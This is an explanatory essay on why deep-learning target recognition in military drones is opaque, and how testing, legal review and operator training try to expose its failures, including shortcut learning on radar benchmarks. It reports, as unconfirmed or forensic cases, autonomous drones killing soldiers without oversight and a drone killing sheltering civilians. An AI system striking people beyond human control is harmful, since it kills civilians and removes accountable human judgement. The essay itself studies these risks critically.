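# The black-box problem in deep-learning weapons, and how testing, evaluation and operator training are meant to reduce it

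## What is a deep-learning weapon, and why do armed forces want one?

A deep-learning weapon uses a trained neural network to help find, identify, follow, choose or attack a target. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer has adjusted using examples; "deep" refers to the many layers of calculation between input and output. Ukraine and Russia both use such weapons, mostly small drones that steer themselves into a vehicle after a pilot has selected it on a screen. Neural networks recognise targets far better than hand-written rules do. But nobody can tell from the parameters why a network gives a particular output, or how it will respond to a new image. This is called the black-box problem, or opacity. Armed forces try to reduce it by testing the weapon before use and training its operators.

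### Rules and training

Older weapons that find their own targets follow hand-written rules. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on enemy radar transmissions, follows a rule close to "fly towards signals of this frequency". An engineer can read that rule and predict what the missile will do in an untested situation, including its mistakes, such as flying towards a civilian radar on the same frequency. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls hand-written AI "procedural AI" and treats it as ordinary software for testing.

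Recognising a tank in a photograph is another matter, because nobody knows how to write the rule. With supervised learning nobody needs to. Developers collect many images and attach a label with the right answer to each: "tank", "truck", "nothing there". The network starts with more or less random parameters, so its first answers are guesses. A training program compares the answers with the labels, computes an error, and works out for every parameter whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would have made the error smaller. It shifts them all a little in the better direction and starts again, over and over. In symbols, let f(x; θ) be the network's output for an image x when its parameters are θ, and let y be the label. Training then looks for parameters that make the average error over the n training images small:

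(1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

where ℓ measures how far an answer lies from its label. Nothing in the expression describes a tank. The network ends up separating tanks from trucks by whatever brought the error down on those n images. Computer-vision networks can have hundreds of millions of parameters, and the Department of Defense points out that these, unlike the coefficients of a traditional regression, generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem.

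Reinforcement learning suits tasks in which no single step has a known right answer. The developer lets the network act, usually in a simulation, and gives it a score, called the reward, for how well the whole attempt went. The developer decides how attempts are scored but doesn't specify how to achieve a high score. Over many attempts, the training program shifts the parameters towards choices that tended to come before high scores. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to each situation the network may encounter. This method has produced chess and Go programs that play at the level of the best humans, and the Department of Defense lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the method's other uses.

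### The network's place in the weapon

Automatic target recognition, the software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data, is decades older than deep learning. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers its history in synthetic aperture radar, which makes images from radar echoes in nearly any weather. The classic design, developed at Lincoln Laboratory in the United States in 1993, had three stages. The first quickly discarded ground that obviously held no target, the second separated real targets from clutter, and the third identified the type of target.

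A present-day weapon goes through much the same sequence and then attacks. A camera, thermal imager or radar supplies the data. Detection locates places where something of interest may be, classification identifies what it probably is, and tracking follows it from one moment to the next. Then a person or a machine selects which object to attack, and the weapon steers towards it and strikes. Deep learning now does much of the detection and classification, and some of the tracking and final steering. A person still usually chooses the target.

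With the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, a pilot selects the target and the onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres. Developers trained the drone's deep-learning network on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight in which a pilot flew it by hand, selected an old car moving along a dirt road, saw a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the stick. The drone then flew to the car by itself.

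The network need not do all of that work. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, describes an earlier demonstration that The Fourth Law gave to CSIS researchers. One algorithm tracked the target, another managed the flight, and a separate neural network kept refining the target's outline. The neural network in such a weapon is a black box, but engineers understand the other parts quite well.

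Russia has a similar drone, the Tyuvik. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, its developers announced serial production in May 2025 and say it strikes by itself once operators have determined the target. Ukraine's long-range drones also use computer vision to navigate. The country's defence ministry says in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) that the drones compare the ground below with stored satellite images when satellite navigation fails, and analyse live video near the end of the flight to identify military equipment.

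AI-enhanced drones have only recently come into large-scale use. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Trench Art, a publication that follows the drone war, dates this large-scale use to 2025 for short-range attack drones and to 2026 for bigger fixed-wing ones.

### Deep learning is not autonomy

Deep-learning weapons and autonomous weapons are different categories, though press accounts often conflate them. Under the US definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. The definition doesn't specify a technology. Lundgren and Wood (2026) observe in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it covers purely mechanical devices as well as the most sophisticated AI, and that landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation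 missiles have met it for decades. A landmine is autonomous under this definition, even though its designer fully understands how it works.

A weapon that uses a neural network does not necessarily choose its own target. The Lupynis pilot, for example, picked the car. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, found that people generally still fly the drones by hand, while networks recognise objects and steer the final stretch. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls this "task-level autonomy". The distinction is less clear when a drone has flown far beyond radio contact and its software identifies equipment in the video. If the operator asked for a truck and several stand in a yard, it is not obvious whether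 the operator or the software selected the one the drone hits.

In two known cases, a weapon seems to have combined a neural network with autonomy. The first is a Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, in which drones reportedly sought out and killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight. The story became public only in June 2026. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice of the New Scientist article on the test, attributes it to a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of a treaty, treats it as fact and gives figures of ten drones and at least two dead.

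The second case is supported by forensic evidence. In July 2026, a Russian drone with experimental AI killed three Ukrainian civilians. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a filling station, and it was flying with no link to any operator. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The operators had chosen the type of target and left the drone to find a specific one. On this account, the fault may well have been in the drone's flying rather than its target recognition, so the case is not clear evidence that a network mistook people for propane tanks.

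Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS found that Ukraine has no official definition and that its forces use "autonomous" roughly as a synonym for "unmanned". The British defence ministry for some years reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and so could state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Some writers also take the word to mean that a machine keeps learning in the field. Lundgren and Wood object that such a weapon could almost certainly never pass the tests armed forces require before fielding it. In Ukraine, engineers retrain the recognition software on new footage and issue updates.

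### What armed forces hope to gain

Before deep learning, engineers specified by hand what a recognition system should look for. A standard radar detector flagged any spot much brighter than its surroundings, adjusting its threshold to the background to keep the rate of false alarms constant. To identify the object, specialists designed measurements, called features, that they expected to differ between vehicle types, such as the pattern of the strongest echoes or the texture of the image. A fairly simple learning algorithm then sorted vehicles by those features. Zhou and colleagues credit this approach, which dominated from the 1990s to the 2010s, with substantial progress under controlled conditions, but it adapted poorly to other conditions. Even a small change in the angle of view can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly, and a camouflage net, a turned turret or a wall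 in front of the vehicle also changes the image. As a result, two images of the same tank may differ more than an image of a tank and an image of a truck.

*YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) describes similar problems with thermal cameras. Weather and time of day change the contrast between a vehicle and the ground behind it. A distant vehicle covers only a few pixels. Military crews, unlike drivers in city traffic, also hide their vehicles on purpose. The US Army's public database of thermal images shows ten vehicles from 72 angles at nine distances, by day and by night. That makes 12,960 combinations, all of them in a desert, so vehicles parked under trees would add more. A programmer working by hand would need measurements that stay reliable across all of them.

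A network learns from the images both which features to use and how to classify by them. Developers can cover a new kind of camouflage by adding examples of it and retraining, without having to invent a new measurement. Recent methods score so high on the best-known radar benchmark that it is hardly useful any more for comparing them.

The gain holds for conditions like those in the training examples. Safdar and colleagues trained a compact network, with about seven million parameters, on vehicles between 1 and 2.5 kilometres away. On new images from the same distances, it scored 99.6 percent on a measure that combines how many vehicles the network finds with how many of its detections are right. At 3 kilometres, half a kilometre beyond the training range, it scored 37.7 percent. Its score at that distance was highest for the T-72 tank, at 62 percent, and fell to 16 percent for the pickup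 truck. Safdar and colleagues offer three explanations: smaller images, less visible structure and different background clutter. Battlefield claims call for similar caution. CSIS credits AI software with countering decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but the same study lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for target recognition.

Armed forces are rushing to buy deep-learning weapons partly for better recognition and partly because an onboard computer can steer a drone without a radio link. A pilot who steers by video sees the scene with a delay, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds in bad cases. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time. Jamming, which drowns the radio link in noise, tends to cut the pilot off during the final approach, when steering matters most, and a hill can also block the link. *Ukrainian Drones Use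 AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025) cites a Ukrainian pilot who said that a strike at 20 kilometres, on what looked like a Russian tank, would have been impossible without AI guidance.

According to the most quoted figure, from CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of drone strikes that succeed from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones do the work of eight or nine. CSIS adds that crews can learn to use such functions in thirty minutes to a day. These numbers rest on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time by CSIS's own account, so their success rate would come closer to doubling. More important for the black-box problem, the figure measures whether a drone reaches a target that a human has usually already confirmed, and it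 gives very little information about how often the network identifies objects correctly.

Developers benefit from not having to specify how to recognise a half-hidden tank in evening light, but this also leaves them without a specification to check the finished network against. An engineer can check the anti-radiation missile's rule against the requirement. For the network, the engineer has only the training images, the labels, a measure of error and a very long list of numbers. The developers wanted the network to recognise tanks, but they optimised it to agree with the labels, and it can do that by using a shortcut, such as the kind of ground on which the tanks in the pictures happened to stand.

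Several people have to do their jobs without that specification. The tester measures what the weapon does under chosen conditions and reports its limits to those who decide whether to buy and field it. The legal reviewer judges whether the state may lawfully use the weapon before it enters service. The commander decides whether and where to use it in a given operation. The operator launches or supervises it, often with poor video and a few seconds to object.

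## What exactly is hidden inside the network?

An engineer can read every parameter in a neural network and still not know what any of them has to do with identifying a tank. People also call a weapon a black box for less mathematical reasons, such as the manufacturer withholding its training data, and these problems need different remedies.

### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), a paper on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three sources of opacity: machine learning itself, corporate or state secrecy, and users' lack of technical knowledge. All three also occur in weapons.

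A network's parameters can be uninterpretable even to experts. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that directly evaluating what a network has learned can be impossible. According to the department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, theory has not yet produced practical tools for determining where a network performs well and where it doesn't.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A network is opaque in practice if it has too many parameters and connections for anyone to go through, or if developers retrain it every few weeks, before anyone could finish. It is opaque in principle if no amount of time would be enough to understand it, for instance because nobody can connect what its layers compute with anything in the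 task. Wood and Rebera think that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

Secrecy about a network comes more from contracts than from mathematics. The developer knows where the training images came from, who labelled them and which earlier versions failed, which would help a tester guess where the network is weak. The Department of Defense tells its testers to expect vendors to call key data proprietary and refuse to share them. Its standard contract clauses make this easier because they mostly predate the recent growth of machine learning, so "data" may not cover the training images and "software" may not cover the trained network. The Department adds that with some systems the government cannot feed chosen images to the network separately and has to test the whole weapon from outside. Before signing, a buyer can pay for access and ask for data cards and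 model cards, short documents that state where the training data came from, what the network is for and what its known weaknesses are.

In other cases somebody has the knowledge but the operator never gets it. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot had no neural network, and GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traced the failure to ordinary software. The computer counted time in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact binary value, so each conversion to seconds was slightly off, and the error grew the longer the battery stayed on. According to BTW Media, after more than 100 hours the error came to about a third of a second, and the radar searched for the Scud 687 metres from the right place.

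The Army had known of the problem for two weeks. GAO reports that Israeli data had shown a loss of accuracy after only eight hours of continuous use, and that the Army then modified the software. On 21 February, users received a warning about "very long" run times, with no definition of "very long". Restarting the computer would have reset the clock, but the crew had not been told after how many hours to restart it. The corrected software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack.

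*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents involving software, describes a similar gap on the destroyer USS John McCain, which hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in 2017, killing ten sailors. The US Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on people trained on older equipment. Better manuals, displays and training would do much to prevent such accidents, and none of these requires a theory of deep learning.

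### Opacity and unpredictability

A black box can still be predictable. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, treats predictability and understandability as separate properties, so a weapon can have one without the other. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if they can follow the reasons for what it does.

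The Patriot's clock arithmetic was readable, but it still surprised the crew. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes these shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. The Department of Defense concedes that large conventional programs can also be nearly impossible to analyse thoroughly. By contrast, a trained network with fixed parameters gives the same answer to the same image every time, and may do very well on images like those in its tests.

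Readable code is most useful after something has gone wrong. Once investigators had found the Patriot's clock error, they could calculate how large it would be after any running time, and programmers could correct that one calculation without changing the rest of the code. When a network mistakes a tractor for a tank, developers can add pictures of tractors and retrain it. But retraining changes the whole network, and the Department of Defense says that nobody can generally predict how, or how much, its performance will change.

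An experiment at US Navy and Air Force laboratories shows that a network can be reliable in one set of conditions and unpredictable in another. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) describe training 50 copies of one network to recognise ten vehicle types in simulated radar images. The copies differed only in their random starting parameters. On new simulated images from almost the same angle, all 50 scored between 88 and 97 percent. On real images from a much steeper angle, the worst copy scored 10.5 percent and the best 95.6 percent. The steep-angle set held only 114 images of two vehicle types, so the exact figures are rough, but the spread is far too large to be sampling error.

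Rainey and colleagues also found that a copy's failures mostly did not coincide with images that were unfamiliar to it, meaning that its internal representation of them lay far from those of the training images. Of four copies examined closely, the most accurate on the steep images classed 96 percent of them as unfamiliar and got 81 percent right, while the least accurate classed 88 percent as unfamiliar and got 26 percent right.

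ARI, an advocacy group, writes in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the performance of learned systems degrades "unpredictably and without warning" outside their training conditions. The 50 copies support at least the claim of unpredictability. UNIDIR uses the term "known unknowns" for failures that are bound to happen, although nobody can foresee any particular one.

Wood and Rebera describe an object-recognition network that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who then checks the video can correct the mistake, but if the same network is used in an autonomous weapon, the weapon may attack. The commander could have kept the weapon out of situations that cause such mistakes only if somebody had known which situations those were.

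### Recognising vehicles without the vehicle

A network can also give the right answer for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical self-driving car whose network has learned to react to a certain shade of red instead of to stop signs. The car passes its tests as long as every red thing in the test images is a stop sign, but on the road it brakes for anything of that colour. Testers can detect this kind of shortcut by showing the network other objects in that shade of red, or stop signs in a different colour.

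Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, did this with synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images from two public benchmarks. One of them, MSTAR, has been a standard benchmark since the US Air Force's research laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released it in the late 1990s. It shows ten military vehicles, each centred in its own image of 128 by 128 pixels. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes radar images as often noisy, coarse and geometrically distorted, so that only an experienced viewer can tell similar ones apart. A person looking through the images would therefore not easily notice that something other than the vehicle reveals the answer.

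Shaya prepared several versions of every picture. One was the full image. Another had a black square over the vehicle, leaving only the ground around it, which radar specialists call clutter. A third kept only a square around the vehicle and blacked out everything else. The square was the same size in every picture of a set, so it did not reveal the vehicle's size. Shaya then trained a modern image-recognition network separately on each version, tested it on new pictures with the same parts blacked out, and averaged the results of three training runs.

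The network identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1 percent of full MSTAR images. When the central 96 by 96 pixels were blacked out, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, it still scored 73.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Blacking out a smaller square barely changed the score (74.9 percent), so the identifying information was spread across the ground rather than located at the vehicle's edges.

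In this collection, the ground differed from one vehicle type to the next, and each type's ground looked much the same in the training and test images. The ground could therefore help reveal whether the vehicle was a BMP-2 or a T-72, which it should not. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the height, density and water content of plants all affect the radar echo, even on flat grassland. It also reports that the ratio of vehicle to ground brightness varied by vehicle type, in the same way in both sets. The details of the collection that might explain this are not public.

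The 73.3 percent score came from a network trained on images containing no vehicles, so it proves that the ground is enough to name most vehicles, but not that a network trained on full images uses the ground. The network scored 98.5 percent when given little besides the vehicle, so it could have ignored the ground with almost no loss of accuracy.

Earlier work suggests that networks use the ground around a vehicle. Shaya traces the finding to 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored high on MSTAR by exploiting the shared ground, and warned against expecting such scores in real conditions. In 2021 Belloni and colleagues blacked out the ground in images given to a network trained on full images. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent, nearly as far as when they blacked out the vehicle. Part of that drop may come from the black area itself,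 which was absent from the training images.

Li and colleagues calculated how much the ground contributed to the decisions of eight networks, using a method that divides credit among the parts of an image. The ground's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent. Someone choosing among the networks by test score would have picked the one that relied most on the ground, which had the highest score, 98.2 percent.

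### New scenes

The second benchmark, ATRNet-STAR, is newer and much larger, with 40 civilian vehicle models in five scenes and from four angles. Its makers contrast it with MSTAR's single grass field. The same shortcut appears in this set, where Shaya's network scored 90.8 percent on full images and 63.3 percent with the vehicle blacked out. Guessing would give 2.5 percent. The vehicles are not always centered, so Shaya also trained a network only on the position of the black square. It scored 5.2 percent, which rules out position as the main explanation for the 63.3 percent.

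The way the benchmark divides its images probably makes the shortcut more effective. The standard version randomly assigns 70 percent of the images to training and 30 percent to testing. Shaya notes that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. Many test images therefore probably have a near-duplicate in the training set that shows the same patch of ground.

ATRNet-STAR also has a harder version, in which a network trains on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and is then tested on a factory, a town and woodland. Shaya's network scored 96.8 percent on held-back images from the training scenes but 22.8 percent on the new scenes. With everything but the vehicle's square blacked out, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent, with gains in all three. The ground, which had previously helped the network, was now lowering its accuracy. This is also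 the best evidence that a network trained on full images uses the ground, since otherwise removing it should have made no difference.

| Test (percent correct) | Full image | Vehicle blacked out | Surroundings blacked out | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, random division | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, the two training scenes | 96.8 | 75.6 | 94.7 | 2.5 |
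| ATRNet-STAR, three new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

However, the shortcut explains only part of the collapse. Blacking out the surroundings recovered 8 of the 74 points lost. The ground may still account for some of the remaining loss, because Shaya left a square 80 pixels wide visible and a typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45. About two thirds of the "vehicle only" picture is therefore not vehicle. The rest of the loss must have other causes, which the experiment does not identify.

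Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a foundation model, which is a network that developers train on a large general collection before others adapt it to a particular task. Its developers hid parts of about 180,000 radar images and trained it to fill them in. Despite this radar training, it relied more on the ground around the vehicle than the network that had started from ordinary photographs did. With the vehicle blacked out, it scored 79.2 percent on MSTAR and 67.5 percent on ATRNet-STAR, four to six points higher than the other network. On full images the two were practically equal, so the difference did not show in the usual score.

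On the new scenes, SARATR-X reached 16.8 percent. Its lower ranking there means little, because the benchmark's makers got the opposite order with a different training recipe, but it scored below 20 percent with both recipes. Shaya suggests, but has not tested, that filling in missing pieces of radar images teaches a network a great deal about the texture of terrain. Others are trying to build the preference for the vehicle into the network's design. For instance, *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) presents a network that separates target features from background features.

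### New angles and missing vehicles

A radar image also changes with the depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down at the ground. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from some angles and tested them on others, always with 230 training images per vehicle model. Networks trained on a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent on images from that angle. The average score was 57 percent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees.

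Training on more angles did not help when the number of images stayed the same. In a test at 45 degrees, a network trained only on images from 30 degrees scored 71.0 percent. Replacing half of those images with images from 15 degrees lowered the score to 63.9 percent, because the network had fewer examples from 30 degrees, the angle that mattered most. The result might be different with far more data at every angle.

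In practice an armed force will have reference images of most vehicles from most angles. Shaya imitated this by training the network on images of 30 models at two angles and the other ten at only one, then testing it at the angle missing for those ten. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network recognised the ten models 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when no model had training images at the test angle. Adding images of the other 30 models at that angle thus made the network worse at recognising the ten. With a gap of 15 degrees the effect was small, 68.6 against 71.0 percent.

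The network had no way to answer "unknown", and its errors were also lopsided. At the 45-degree gap, it labeled 89.5 percent of images of the missing models as one of the 30 models in the library, compared with 75 percent from guessing. Shaya's explanation is that the network had learned to treat the look of the steep angle as a sign of those 30 models, which would be another shortcut. It named the 30 correctly 69 percent of the time, so someone watching would have thought it fairly competent at that angle.

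For a weapon, which vehicles are misidentified matters as much as how many. Armed forces put more effort into collecting pictures of enemy vehicles than of farm trucks, so the vehicles missing from a library may well be those that nobody should attack. Shaya proposes a simple precaution that doesn't require a better network. The radar's angle is always known, so software can compare it with the angle of the nearest reference image for each candidate vehicle and pass the decision to a human analyst when the difference is large.

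### Why the usual test missed the shortcut

MSTAR's standard test follows the normal practice of training the network on one set of images and testing it on a separate set. But both sets came from the same collection, so the ground was an equally good clue to the vehicle's identity in both. More test images from the same fields would only have measured the 99 percent score more precisely. As Li and colleagues put it, the bias in the dataset and the black-box nature of the network normally hide the fault together. Engineers would find it if they could read the parameters and see that the network relied on the grass, or if they tested the network on images from somewhere else, where its score would drop.

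Shaya exposed the shortcut without interpreting any of the network's parameters, using two extra training runs for each setting. Controls like this give the Department of Defense some of the evidence it wants that a network which passes its tests is not simply "getting lucky". They require the training images and the ability to retrain the network, both of which Shaya had. Blacking out parts of the images shown to a finished network requires less access, but the tester must still be able to feed it images. If the contract rules that out, the vendor's secrecy also hides any shortcut in its network.

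All of this evidence comes from research benchmarks. None of it involved a fielded weapon, and it doesn't show how many weapons in service depend on shortcuts. Shaya, the sole author, used public datasets, including one of civilian cars, buses and trucks, and ran the main experiments on one type of network. The MSTAR result is the most secure, since several groups had found the same thing with other methods over two decades.

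A control like this also tests only what somebody already suspects. Researchers had suspected the ground since 2004, so Shaya knew to black it out. Nobody has yet explained why accuracy on the new scenes stayed at 30.8 percent after most of the ground was blacked out.

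## What does the law require people to know about the weapon?

Deep-learning weapons fall under the general rules of the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. States wrote most of these rules into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. No treaty in force mentions neural networks or requires anyone to explain how one works. The rules depend mainly on what people can expect a weapon to do, so a sound prediction of its effects will usually satisfy them. An explanation of the network is useful when that prediction is in doubt, for instance because nobody has tested the weapon on the kind of ground where a commander wants to use it.

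Suppose a state that has joined the Protocol wants to buy a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The operator marks a search area on a map, sets a time limit and chooses "armoured vehicles" as the target. A neural network then searches the thermal images, and the munition attacks the first vehicle that the network classifies as armoured with enough confidence, without anyone confirming the target. In the maker's tests, the network recognised 95 percent of armoured vehicles and mistook 1 percent of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. The munition and its figures are invented to illustrate the real legal steps.

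### Reviewing the munition

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States usually give this job to military lawyers, who rely on engineers for the test results. The Protocol does not specify a method or a minimum amount of testing. It binds only its parties, which do not include the United States or Turkey. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law extends the duty to other states. The US reviews its weapons under its own rules, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomy.

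*Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) separates the question of whether a weapon is unlawful by nature from the question of whether particular uses of it are unlawful. A weapon is unlawful by nature if it is likely to cause unnecessary suffering, or if nobody can direct it at a lawful target or control its effects. The munition carries an ordinary warhead, so it is unlikely to cause unnecessary suffering, and it can clearly hit a lawful target such as a tank. Many experts hold that a weapon with some lawful uses is not unlawful by nature. If so, the reviewer's main task is to work out which uses are lawful.

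The network's accuracy cannot settle this alone, because the result also depends on who is in the search area. If the area contains M armoured and C civilian vehicles, and the network recognises a share d of the first and mistakes a share f of the second, then the proportion of its "targets" that are really civilian is

f·C / (f·C + d·M)

On open ground with 20 armoured vehicles and 5 civilian ones, about 0.3 percent of the vehicles the network picks out would be civilian. Along a road with 2 armoured vehicles and 400 civilian ones, the figure would be 68 percent for the same network with the same test scores. A reviewer could therefore approve the munition for open ground that civilians have left and forbid its use over busy roads.

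To write those conditions, the reviewer needs error rates for each kind of vehicle in each kind of setting, but doesn't need to know how the network produces its answers. However, the calculation assumes the 1 percent error rate will hold wherever the munition flies. If the network relies on a shortcut, such as treating vehicles in fields as armoured and vehicles on asphalt as civilian, a farmer's truck in a field would be in far more danger than a 1 percent error rate implies. With a reliable explanation of the network, the reviewer could find a shortcut that nobody had thought to test for.

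### Distinguishing military from civilian targets

Under the rule of distinction, those who plan, order or carry out an attack may direct it only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Some objects, such as tanks, are military by nature. Others become military through their location, purpose or use, and stop being military when that changes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that an autonomous weapon might strike the bus after it has returned to civilian service.

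A better network would not solve that problem, because the bus looks the same in both roles. A camera image can't show which role the bus is in, and neither can an explanation of how the network processed the image. This is a reason to leave pickup trucks off the hypothetical munition's target list, even if the network learns to recognise them perfectly.

The Protocol also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that people are civilians, and to presume the same of objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. It does not quantify doubt, and Hughes, a legal scholar at Lancaster University who has written a book chapter on deep learning and target recognition, found that neither the official commentary nor the case law specifies how confident an attacker must be of aiming at a specific military objective. Engineers who set the munition's confidence threshold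 at, say, 90 percent are therefore making a decision with legal consequences but no legal figure to follow.

### Who checks the target, and when?

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, breaks this duty into four parts. The attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the object is a lawful target, and confirm that this object is the one the weapon will strike. Sari calls the last part "individuation".

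The pilot of a Lupynis drone can complete all four before releasing the stick, because the target is already on the screen. The pilot then needs to know only how reliably the drone will stay on that target. The operator of the munition can decide in advance that enemy tanks are lawful targets, but can't verify a particular tank at launch because the munition finds one later.

The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of Sari's argument, compares two weapons already in service. The Israeli Harpy searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. People assembled the library and set the required confidence, while the weapon picks out the individual radar. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, matches camera images against learned representations of target types. The machine does more of the work here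 because, like the hypothetical munition, it has to use visible features as stand-ins for the legally relevant ones.

The ICRC and Sari disagree about when people must have this knowledge. In its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC says the attack begins when someone activates the weapon. By then, commanders must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole search area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC reasons that people cannot delegate legal judgements to a machine. It accepts that nobody could assess all this without strict limits on the weapon's targets, area and time.

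Sari objects that nobody can verify a specific target before the weapon has found it. The ICRC says that attackers must keep gathering information during an attack, but when a weapon selects its own targets, only the machine is there to do so. Sari argues that if people had to complete every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion that the ICRC does not draw. Sari would allow delegating a verification task to the system if the operator can anticipate how the system will perform it and account for that performance afterwards.

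The disagreement makes little practical difference for the munition over empty ground. If the only vehicles there are enemy tanks, the commander can assess all the likely strikes in advance. On the busy road, the ICRC's approach rules the munition out because some possible strikes would hit civilians. Sari's approach could allow it with a better network, provided that somebody can predict how that network will behave in traffic. Both approaches require people to know how the weapon behaves before they launch it, and Sari's also requires records of what it did.

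### Weighing the harm to bystanders

Attacking even a correctly identified tank may be unlawful if the tank stands beside a crowded shelter. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Those who plan or decide on the attack must make this comparison beforehand, so they need to know the size of the blast, who is likely to be near the target, and how much destroying the target would help.

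A prediction is again enough in principle, but the munition's network provides only part of it. The network was trained to find vehicles, so the commander would learn nothing about the shelter from even a perfect explanation of why it recognised a tank. Salmanowitz cites a similar weakness in some existing loitering munitions, which detect radars but cannot recognise nearby civilians.

The Lieber Institute article describes three ways to deal with this. The munition could send the necessary images to a person, who would make the decision, but this would slow the attack and require a working radio link. Engineers could try to automate the proportionality judgement, but there is wide agreement that current systems cannot make it. Or the munition could break off whenever a strike might require such a judgement. This option requires the least advanced technology but makes the weapon less useful,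 because the munition would also have to break off an attack on a tank parked beside an empty civilian house.

Salmanowitz suggests that a future weapon might attack only if its own explanation met set criteria. That would help only if the explanation correctly described what the network had done.

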